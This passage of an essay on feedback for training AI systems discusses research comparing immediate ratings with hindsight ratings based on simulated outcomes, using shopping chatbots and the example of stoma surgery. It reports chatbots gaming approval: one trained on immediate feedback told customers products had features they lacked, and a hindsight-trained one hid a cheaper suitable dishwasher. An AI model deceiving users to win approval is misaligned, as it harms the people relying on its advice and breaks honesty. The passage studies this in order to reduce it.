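In the earlier invented figures, 80% of people with stomas valued their lives at 0.8 and the rest at 0.5, an average of 0.74. If a chatbot persuades a rater that the good outcome is 95% likely, she expects an average of 0.785. Immediate feedback rewards the chatbot for the extra 0.045 gained by exaggerating. Hindsight feedback does not, because nothing the chatbot says can change the simulated probabilities, although the simulation may still be wrong.

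The researchers tested this mainly on shopping. A chatbot knew the features of three products, and a customer who couldn't see them had to rely on its advice. An AI model played the customers and provided the ratings for training. Each outcome then received a score for its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the cheapest suitable option's price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

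One small model trained on immediate feedback learned to mislead customers, telling them that products had features they lacked. By the end of training, its satisfaction ratings were nearly perfect, but its advice had an average value of −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the average value was 0.18, and it was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with a slightly newer model trained in one of the two ways.

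| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people were about equally satisfied with both versions, so those ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest one. This is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor measure of whether advice helped. Training the honest version on shopping also raised its average score on a set of tests for invented facts from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback left the score at 0.43. The benefit may extend to other subjects, though the models were small and are now old.

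Hindsight did not remove every incentive to mislead. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable model, although there was another for $770. The customer learned only that the dishwasher she bought had the right racks, so she had no reason to complain. Similarly, a woman who has stoma surgery finds out what life with a stoma is like, but not how she would have done on a new drug.

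The theory behind the method assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed, and in the human study, the researchers told participants which feature they needed. Hindsight therefore corrects mistaken forecasts, such as the belief that a bag will leak every day. It doesn't settle whose values should be used to judge an outcome that changes those values, which is the problem that models with changing rewards are meant to describe.

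With fixed preferences, simulating further ahead is always safer. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps can't exceed

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible scores for a single step. If γ is 0.9, the limit after ten steps is 31% of the largest possible difference between two outcomes, and after fifty steps it is 0.5%. But the further ahead a simulation goes, the more time the person has to change. If it ends with a woman delighted with her stoma two years later, the rater may simply adopt her verdict. That would bring back the problem of relying on approval that the surgery itself helped to produce.

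A developer could reduce this problem by having the simulation show raters how often the bag leaked, how much pain the woman was in and whether she went back to work, but not how glad she was. Raters who are still considering surgery could then judge those facts by their present values. Afterwards, the developer could show them her verdict and record whether it changed their minds.

This suggests a useful role for people with stomas even if their votes get no extra weight. An AI model can look up whether a television has the right resolution, but it may simulate the second month with a stoma poorly. Patients could write the outcomes or correct the simulated ones, though Liang and colleagues did not test this. A simulation based only on patients who adapted well would make every answer in favour of surgery look better than it should to every rater.

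### The experiments side by side

| Study | What it tested | What it found | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | African American, LGBTQ and general rater pools | Small differences, in both directions | Whether having changed affects ratings |
| Phutane and colleagues | Disabled and non-disabled raters | Disabled raters scored prejudiced comments about a point higher | People born disabled against people who became disabled |
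| Smith and colleagues | Disabled people's critiques against GPT-4o's | Equal agreement, but a preference for GPT-4o's | Non-disabled critics, and critiques with personal examples |
| Munir and colleagues | Recruiting for experience, and a conversation about it | No clear effect of recruitment on harm ratings; the conversation raised harm ratings and disagreement | Finer screening, and raters whose values had changed |
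| Klingefjord and colleagues | Ranking values by which ones people judge wiser | One value common among experienced people rose to the top | Real stories of change, shifts in focus, and a trained chatbot |
| Liang and colleagues | Rating advice after a simulated outcome | More valuable decisions and less regret | Outcomes that change the user's values |
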